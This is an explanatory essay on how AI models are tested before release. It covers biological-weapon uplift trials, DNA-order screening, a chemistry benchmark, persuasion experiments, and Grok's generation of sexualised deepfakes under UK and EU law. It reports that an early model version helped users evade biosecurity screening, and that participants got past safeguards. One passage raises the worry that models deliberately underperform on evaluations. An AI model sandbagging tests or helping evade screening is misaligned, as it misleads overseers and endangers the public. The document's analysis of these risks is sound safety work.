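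Early access makes legitimate users wait longer, and each additional partner is another organisation from which the model, or a list of unrepaired flaws, could leak. It also helps only those who can act on what they find. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the security training company Immersive asked whether findings from large-scale AI searches will be prioritised and resolved or will "simply disappear into the abyss". A town council with two IT staff, for example, may already have more warnings than it can handle.

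Early access is therefore most justified for the makers of widely used software, such as browsers, operating systems and databases. Astra found new flaws in these products, and a few teams can fix flaws in them for millions of people who will never use the model. An organisation whose main problem is weak passwords gains much less from a month with a frontier model, because it doesn't need the model to know what to fix.

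## Can tests detect help with biological weapons?

Tests can show whether a model gives accurate advice about biology, but they are much worse at showing whether that advice would help someone make a weapon they couldn't otherwise make. In a cyber test, the model carries out the attack itself, whereas in biology it mostly gives advice. A person then has to obtain materials, handle living cells and repeat failed experiments, possibly for months.

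### Why testers can't try the real task

Making a dangerous pathogen to test how much a model helps would be illegal, and an accident could start an outbreak. Successful attacks are "exceedingly rare", according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so past cases offer little guidance and warnings about catastrophe rest on limited evidence.

The events that worry officials most are rarer still. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, has published a strategy for preventing events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. If a model raised the yearly chance of such an event from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, the change would be very serious, but no experiment could measure it.

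The number of steps also makes a test result hard to interpret. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. Even if a model made one step certain to work, the overall chance would only rise from 0.8% to 1.6%.

The same arithmetic gives a larger effect if a model helps a little with every step. Raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 71% would raise the overall chance to about 9%, nearly twelve times as high. These figures aren't forecasts, because real steps aren't independent and someone who fails can often try again. But a tester who measures a modest improvement on one task can't tell from that alone whether the effect on the whole project is negligible or large.

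Steph Guerra, who led RAND's work on the strategy, distinguishes three ways AI could add to the danger. A model could help a person overcome the technical and practical barriers to getting a weapon, help them evade the controls on materials, or enable designs that don't exist in nature. Most of the published evidence is about the first.

### Substitutes for the real task

The cheapest substitute is an exam such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why an experiment might have gone wrong and how to fix it. Leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took in 2025, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

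When models scored below experts on such exams, companies could cite the scores as evidence that the risk was low. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far, writing for the testing organisation METR (2026), notes that companies can no longer make this argument, because models now beat experts on most of these exams. But the high scores don't establish that the risk is high. An exam measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

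Experts can also question a model as an attacker might and judge its answers, which can reveal things that an exam would miss. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The developer added safeguards after his test, though he thought them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real harm. An expert's alarm can't settle that dispute, because it doesn't show what a beginner would have found without the chatbot or could have done with the answer.

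In a planning exercise, the model or a person using it writes out a whole procedure, and experts grade it. The British institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Someone who has never done lab work can still fail to carry out a correct plan.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came closer to measuring uplift by comparing beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet. They used eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

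The study is good evidence that AI helps beginners a lot with written biology tasks. The comparison with experts is weaker, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was small. Ten people did most of the written work, and another 47, all with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one longer task each. Models working alone often did better than participants using them, so the participants weren't getting the best out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

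The most realistic substitute is laboratory work on a harmless organism. Unlike the other substitutes, it tests whether people can physically carry out the advice. But it is slow, and researchers still have to guess how success with a harmless organism relates to success with a dangerous one.

OpenAI has begun to use cheaper approximations of laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation and designs checks on its own results. In another, it predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have run but not yet published. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, so this test avoids a common flaw in exams, but 21 experiments is a small sample.

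### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

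Together, the five tasks imitated how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group used the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

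The researchers had chosen their main measure in advance, which was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial provides no evidence that AI made people worse at the work.

The AI group seemed to do slightly better on partial measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

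Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers built a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, they chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the interval includes 1, which would mean AI has no effect.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

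The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. AI companies benefit when a study finds that their products don't help bioterrorists. But the researchers registered their main measure before the work began, and the funders had no authority over the design, so this conflict of interest is a small concern.

### What the trial can rule out

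The trial was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate, which would matter a great deal if many people tried. The usual formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). If the internet-only rate is 6.6% and AI doubles it to 13.2%, the first term is 7.84, the second is about 0.176 and the divisor is about 0.0044. The formula gives about 317 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and would need about 250 people in each group.

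The same formula shows how quickly the number grows as the effect gets smaller.

| Effect of AI on the success rate | Rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times | 9.4% | about 1,500 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 317 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 99 |
| 4 times | 26.4% | about 51 |

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder for beginners than the researchers expected, and they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

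The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right. For the core sequence, the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet-only success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling.

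The result surprised many specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts from this survey that Hong and colleagues cite were that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. These forecasts overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

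We can learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. In other ways, real conditions might be easier, because an attacker could study at home and wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

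### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people attribute the low success rates to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work and that no text fully conveys. If this is the main barrier, better models won't help beginners much. Another explanation is that the 2025 models gave bad advice, which newer models could correct.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for evidence in the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on one decision in the DNA task that people could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, which made it look as if the rest had failed at the hands-on lab work. The notebooks showed that only 29 began their last attempt with a combination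 and a method that could have worked.

On those figures, up to 41% of the people who had a workable plan succeeded, about twice the rate the original count implied. The true effect of correct advice is probably smaller, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

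SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also question how hard the practical part is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience is risky. That is a reasonable warning about policy, but only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided, so inexperience was evidently still a considerable obstacle in 2025.

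The trial is now well out of date as a guide to the most capable models. Participants had access even to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, for only about the last two weeks. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect a larger effect from newer models, but it can't show how much larger.

One difficulty is the time a trial takes. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, according to METR. A team of four spent more than a year preparing the trial. It cost $1.9 million, so one large enough to detect a doubling might cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to size. Governments could afford that, but they would also need to find people able to run it.

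The METR article therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests measure the right thing. This only makes sense for models whose developers can tighten the safeguards later, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

### What developers have concluded

Without trials of current models, developers have to judge the risk from exams, simulations and outside experts. OpenAI has rated its leading models "High" for biological and chemical risk since July 2025, at first as a precaution. Its 2025 framework reserved "High" for models that could meaningfully help people with basic training create known threats. The next level up, "Critical", was for models that could help experts create dangerous new ones.

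When a company gives a model a precautionary rating, it is saying only that it can't rule out the danger, not that the danger exists. By 2026 OpenAI had made its wording firmer. In November it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the High threshold. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests that inform the High and Critical decisions.

Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, and in 2026 it concluded that its models had reached only the threshold for known ones. In 2025, it had decided to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, based partly on its own trials with beginners. Zhang and colleagues note that previous uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants, and a trial that small can detect only a very large effect.

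SecureBio, an outside group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including a version without biological safeguards that OpenAI never released. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished their report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

SecureBio found that Astra was still highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more so than earlier models. It also found that, with the outer filters off, an early version of Astra rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused them throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have got the help. Still, the trained refusals are meant to work when a filter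 fails, and the test led OpenAI to repair them before release.

These checks don't establish that OpenAI set the thresholds correctly. SecureBio could compare Astra with its predecessors and attack its safeguards, but no outside test can show which exam score corresponds to meaningful help with a weapon. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post about OpenAI's system card, the blogger thezvi doubts that the models have reached the Critical level in biology but isn't confident that they haven't. The blogger also worries that the models might be underperforming on purpose in tests, which would mean they are more capable than their scores suggest.

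Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons is probably the hardest to check. A test would need teams of experts instead of beginners, and the researchers would have to define success for a weapon nobody has made before. An experiment that answered the question could also produce the dangerous knowledge.

### DualChem, a government test for chemistry

The American government has started to build its own tests in a related field, chemistry. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin.

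Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale's researchers wrote questions whose answers have both good and bad uses, such as how to make a certain kind of molecule. These are more realistic, since an attacker is unlikely to state a harmful purpose. They also make refusals harder to judge, because a model that declined every ambiguous question would be useless to chemists.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model scored roughly 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

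According to its published description, DualChem measures a model's accuracy and caution. Scale also describes it as a measure of how much a model helps a beginner, but it doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't. It is also unclear what 50% accuracy means for safety. A beginner who can't tell the correct half from the rest might be misled as often as helped. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, saw this problem in the laboratory, where models produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

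DualChem's main advantage is that Scale and the government keep the data private, so developers can't train their models on it. The centre can give each new model the same questions and compare the results. But Scale and the government announced the partnership in February 2025, 20 months before its first benchmark appeared, and developers released several generations of frontier models in that time. Scale sells testing services and hopes to build similar benchmarks in other fields, so other specialists should check its claims about DualChem if they can without exposing the questions.

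### Specialised biological design models

Biological design models, like chatbots, could help with a biological weapon. They learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and they predict how a change will affect an organism or propose new molecules. Scientists use them to look for drugs and vaccines. In 2026 researchers used such models to design new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released worldwide since 2019.

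Most of these tools fall outside the reviews that governments have set up. The American agreements are with a few companies that build large general-purpose models, and Executive Order 14409 covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. Biden's revoked order did set a separate, much lower computing threshold for models trained on biological sequences. A government could extend its agreements to the makers of biological tools, but with more than a thousand of them it would have to choose carefully.

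Such a tool is difficult to test because, unlike a chatbot, it may propose a molecule that nobody has ever made, and the only sure way to find out whether the molecule is dangerous is to make it. Testers can check predictions against old experiments or use harmless stand-ins, but a tool might do well on those and badly on a new pathogen, or the reverse.

For a long time, people without training couldn't do much with these tools. Lee and colleagues tested seven frontier models as agents to see whether general-purpose models could now operate the tools for untrained people. Many scored around 80% at picking a suitable tool for a stated function, but all did worse when the same kind of question was part of a realistic project. The agents could also run two real tools on simple tasks, though most did so unreliably and often mishandled data.

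The closed models often refused tasks, especially those involving viral proteins. The refusals are reassuring about the models' safeguards, but the results may understate what the models could do without them. Giving the agents more biological information didn't reliably improve their work, so even an expert might struggle to predict what help an agent needs.

Testing a chatbot alone will miss what a person could do by combining it with specialised biological tools that anyone can download, so testers also have to give the model those tools. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends that developers filter the inputs and outputs of biological tools. Filters would help only with tools that people use through a developer's servers.

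### Would it be better to control DNA orders?

Because AI models are hard to test, some specialists would rather control the materials. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" on the way to a biological weapon, because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on it. The think tank also notes that the materials for building one virus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would now cost less than $1,000.

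The supplier screens an order before shipping it, by checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Big Think explains that many companies sort orders like a traffic light, with yellow for a sequence that may come from a pathogen but isn't dangerous by itself. In a 2015 study, about 5% of orders to members of the industry's main screening association matched something of concern. A person then has to decide which of those matches matter, and this is costly for the supplier.

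The case for giving priority to screening is strong. A supplier doesn't need to know which AI model advised the customer, or whether any did, so screening still works when the advice comes from a Chinese model, a stolen one or an open-weight model without safeguards. It also avoids the measurement problem, because the supplier examines an actual order rather than predicting how thousands of people might use a chatbot.

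But screening has gaps. An attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen, and some dangerous organisms exist in nature, so nobody needs to order their DNA. The American screening rules work through federal research funding, so they don't cover private buyers without federal money. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argued in early 2026 that the law should make screening mandatory and that countries should agree on common rules. Screening that compares orders with known threats might also miss new sequences produced by design models.

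Others reply that governments don't have to choose. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats safeguards on models and oversight of DNA synthesis as critical chokepoints. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also calls for both model evaluation and screening. RAND's strategy has nine protective measures, on the grounds that an attacker could get around any one of them.

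A second layer of protection adds less if the same method defeats both layers. If each layer stops 90% of attempts and they work independently, 1% get through. If every attempt that gets past the first also gets past the second, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. A chatbot that explains how to evade screening creates this kind of risk, because someone who has broken through its safeguards may be better prepared to get past the DNA supplier's screening.

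SecureBio's test of whether Astra would help with evading screening is therefore among the more useful biological tests a reviewer can run. The tester checks whether the model would weaken a specific barrier, and doesn't have to estimate the chance of a pandemic or find out whether a beginner can grow cells. Both the developer and the people who run the screening can act on the result.

Better screening of DNA orders would probably protect more people from engineered pathogens than model testing would, because it also covers the models that nobody reviews. Model testing costs little enough that few governments have to choose between the two. The more realistic risk is that a government treats a reassuring model test as a reason to leave DNA suppliers unregulated. The trial that reassured people most in 2026 used models from 2025, whereas screening also protects against misuse of next year's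 models, at least when the supplier can recognise the sequence.

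## Can tests detect a risk of misinformation and deepfakes?

Misinformation and deepfakes, which officials tend to mention together, cover three problems that each need their own kind of test. A model can write false or misleading text. It can change the opinions of someone who talks to it, whether or not what it says is true. It can also fabricate images, audio or video of real people. Testers can measure persuasion fairly well, and they can find out in an afternoon whether a product will turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude. But nobody can measure before release how many people will see a particular false claim or believe it.

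| Problem | What testers can measure before release | What depends on people after release |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading text | How often the model's factual claims are wrong; whether it writes a false story on request | Who publishes the text, why, and how many people see it |
| Persuasion of individuals | How far a conversation moves people's opinions | Who starts such conversations, how often, and what rival persuaders are doing |
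| Fabricated images, audio or video | Whether the product refuses; whether its output carries a detectable label | Whether the person consented, where people share the material, and whether viewers take it for real |

### False text

Tests are least useful for false text, because writing it takes no special skill. Any chatbot can write a message claiming that a polling station has closed, but a person can write one in about a minute. A tester can check whether the model refuses to write the message, but can't know whether it would be used in a class on spotting hoaxes, in a novel, or by a campaign that plans to send it to 100,000 voters on election morning. The harm also depends far more on having the voters' phone numbers than on how well the message is written.

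Testers can measure how often a model gets facts wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims that models made while arguing about British politics. They had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely on a subset of the claims, with a correlation of 0.84.

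It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The newest models weren't always the most accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older. The researchers had told the models to persuade people, so these error rates may not apply to ordinary use. Still, a developer would want to know before release if its new model was less accurate than an old one.

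However, officials can learn little about disinformation from an error rate, because disinformation depends on someone deciding to deceive. A very accurate model can still write a convincing lie when a user asks for one.

### Measuring persuasion

The accuracy figures come from a study designed mainly to measure persuasion. Hackenburg and his co-authors, several of them at UK AISI, released it as a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published it that December. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for up to ten turns with a model that tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance, and then rated their agreement again. The effect was the difference, in percentage points, between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

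Some common fears turned out to be exaggerated. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one point to its effect. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after its initial training.

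Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive.

The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model optimised for persuasion in every way they studied would move people by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors don't seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more convincing.

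### Models against expert persuaders

The experiment left open whether a model can persuade people better than a skilled human can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a model or a person. UK AISI funded the paper, which was first released in June 2026.

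The human persuaders had a strong incentive, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
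| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

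The models' advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies to match, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

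Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because people gave up real money, although the amounts were small.

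### Could a government run this test before release?

Testers could measure how persuasive a new model is fairly cheaply. With about 1,000 conversations in each group of human persuaders, the 2026 study measured the models' lead over them to within about 1.5 points. A test of one new model wouldn't need expert persuaders, only people to talk to the model and a control group. If 2,000 people each spent half an hour on it at the study's rate of £12 an hour, their pay would come to £12,000. Fees and staff would add to that, but the total should be far below the cost of the laboratory trial in biology. UK AISI already has the method, though the ministers who set out its remit in 2025 didn't mention misinformation. Testers may well be able to measure persuasion more directly than a model's help with biological weapons, because they can observe the effect itself instead of a substitute for it.

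Testers would still have to draw out the model's full ability. If they used a plain instruction instead of one that emphasises facts, they would underestimate it by roughly two points. Users can also improve a model after release. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

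That result also weakens the case for holding back a new model on the grounds that it persuades well. A campaign that can't get the newest model may be able to persuade people about as well with a free one.

### From an experiment to an election

A 13-point shift in an experiment doesn't mean that 13% of voters would switch sides. The participants rated single policies, such as a tax or a transport plan, but most people choose between parties or candidates for many reasons. The participants were also paid to take part and talked for a median of 14 minutes, while a voter can delete an unwanted political message immediately.

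The effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with participants in the newer experiments, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval: 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

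Suppose a campaign got one voter in 20 to have such a conversation, which would be very difficult. Average agreement with its policy would rise by about 0.65 points across the electorate that day, and about 0.1 points of that rise would remain ten months later if the effect faded as it did in the follow-up. A 0.65-point rise could matter in a very close election if the conversations took place just before the vote. But both estimates assume that typical voters respond like paid volunteers and that the other side does nothing.

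The estimate could also be too low. A campaign can contact the same person repeatedly, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or diminish. People also ask chatbots about politics on their own initiative, so a developer whose model consistently favoured one side could influence far more voters than any campaign.

A persuasion test therefore works well for comparing models but not for predicting elections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see something online usually varies much more than how persuasive it is. An election authority that wanted to know whether AI was affecting a vote would learn more from the number of automated conversations a campaign was holding than from a persuasion test, but it can find out that number only after the model is released.

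### Why reviewing one new image model gives little warning

Models get more persuasive as they improve, but a deepfake only needs to be good enough for its purpose, and tools good enough to humiliate a classmate have been available for a while. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on 2 December 2026, the day a ban on them came into force.

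A finding that a new image model can make realistic fake nudes would be correct but almost useless as a warning, because people can already make them with other tools. It would therefore fail one of the five conditions for useful warning. Officials would learn more from a finding that a model can do something no public tool can, but a review of its cyber skills wouldn't reveal that.

Most people who misuse an image tool probably aren't determined enough to search for a specialised one, so it matters whether a popular app refuses harmful requests. Testers can check this by asking the app to make a sexual image of a real person. This kind of safeguard test is more useful here than a capability test, because it's already well known that image models can draw naked people.

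### Grok

The most public failure of this kind involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. According to Briefly's news summary *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, xAI added an image-editing feature in late December 2025, and within days users were making sexualised images of real women and girls with it. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, estimated that the tool generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January.

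The same group had looked at 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reports. Minimal attire includes swimwear, and some images may have shown people who consented or who don't exist, so the 53% doesn't show how many images were illegal.

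Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. By 15 January X had announced measures to stop Grok from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) called this a "welcome development" but continued to investigate. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop Grok from "undressing" real people in places where that is illegal. X was therefore able to add a safeguard within about three weeks, but did so only after the harm was public.

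A pre-release test of the feature would almost certainly have caught this. Testers could have uploaded photographs of adult volunteers and asked Grok to remove their clothes, using a few dozen wordings. Even if Grok had complied only one time in five, 20 attempts would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem. Users found it within days without any special skill.

Current government reviews would probably have missed it, because they concentrate on new frontier models and this was a new feature in an existing product. xAI's agreement with the American testing centre also dates only from May 2026. Even a warning might not have stopped the launch, because if xAI had deliberately chosen loose restrictions, a test would only have confirmed what the company already knew.

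British law already had something closer to a solution. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. A duty like this covers new features as well as new models, although the company does the assessment itself. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that X could be fined up to 10% of its global revenue.

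The Grok case also limits the argument that deepfake tools are already public, because a product can add a lot of harm without adding a new ability. Undressing sites existed before Grok had the feature, but putting the same ability inside a large social network made it far easier to use and gave people somewhere to post the results.

### Testing for images of child abuse

Some of the Grok images appeared to show children. Making or possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime, so testers might break the law if they check whether a model can produce one and it does.

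In November 2025 the British government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill to give authorised testers a legal defence when they check whether AI models can produce child abuse images. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to find and remove abuse images online. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explains in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, that the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the plan as a way to test models before their release.

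The bill became law on 29 April 2026 and takes effect on 29 June, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a guide by the law firm Kingsley Napley. But the Act doesn't authorise any particular tester. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a "delegated power", which means a minister has to permit an organisation to test before the defence protects it.

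Testing is also optional. Some campaigners wanted Parliament to require developers to test, according to Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Their argument is good because the developers most likely to volunteer are those already trying to prevent abuse. A duty would reach careless companies too, though it would do little to stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it privately on illegal images. The Act addresses that case by making it an offence to possess an AI tool built to generate such images.

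### The European ban

The European Union has made the lack of safeguards illegal in itself. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission didn't include this ban in the changes it proposed in November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, national governments and the European Parliament added it in March 2026, after the outrage over Grok.

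The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bars companies from putting a system on the market in two cases. The first is when the system's purpose is to make such images. The second is when people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical changes, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. This is narrower than a ban on every system that can make such images, which would cover most image generators.

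A company with good safeguards doesn't break the law every time someone gets past them. The duty is therefore less absolute than Euronews (2026) made it sound when it said that the provisional deal in May would require companies to build in permanent safety blocks. Regulators can check most of the rule by trying ordinary requests, recording how often the product complies, reporting the failures to the company and seeing whether it fixes them. They don't need access to the model's weights, and they can repeat the test after every update.

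A product can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, so the safest course for a company is to refuse all such requests about real people. The ban covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it may not cover a fake picture of a politician in a bikini, one of the images that caused anger over Grok. It's unclear what counts as a significant technical change when a user can delete an open-weight model's safety filter with one line of code. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

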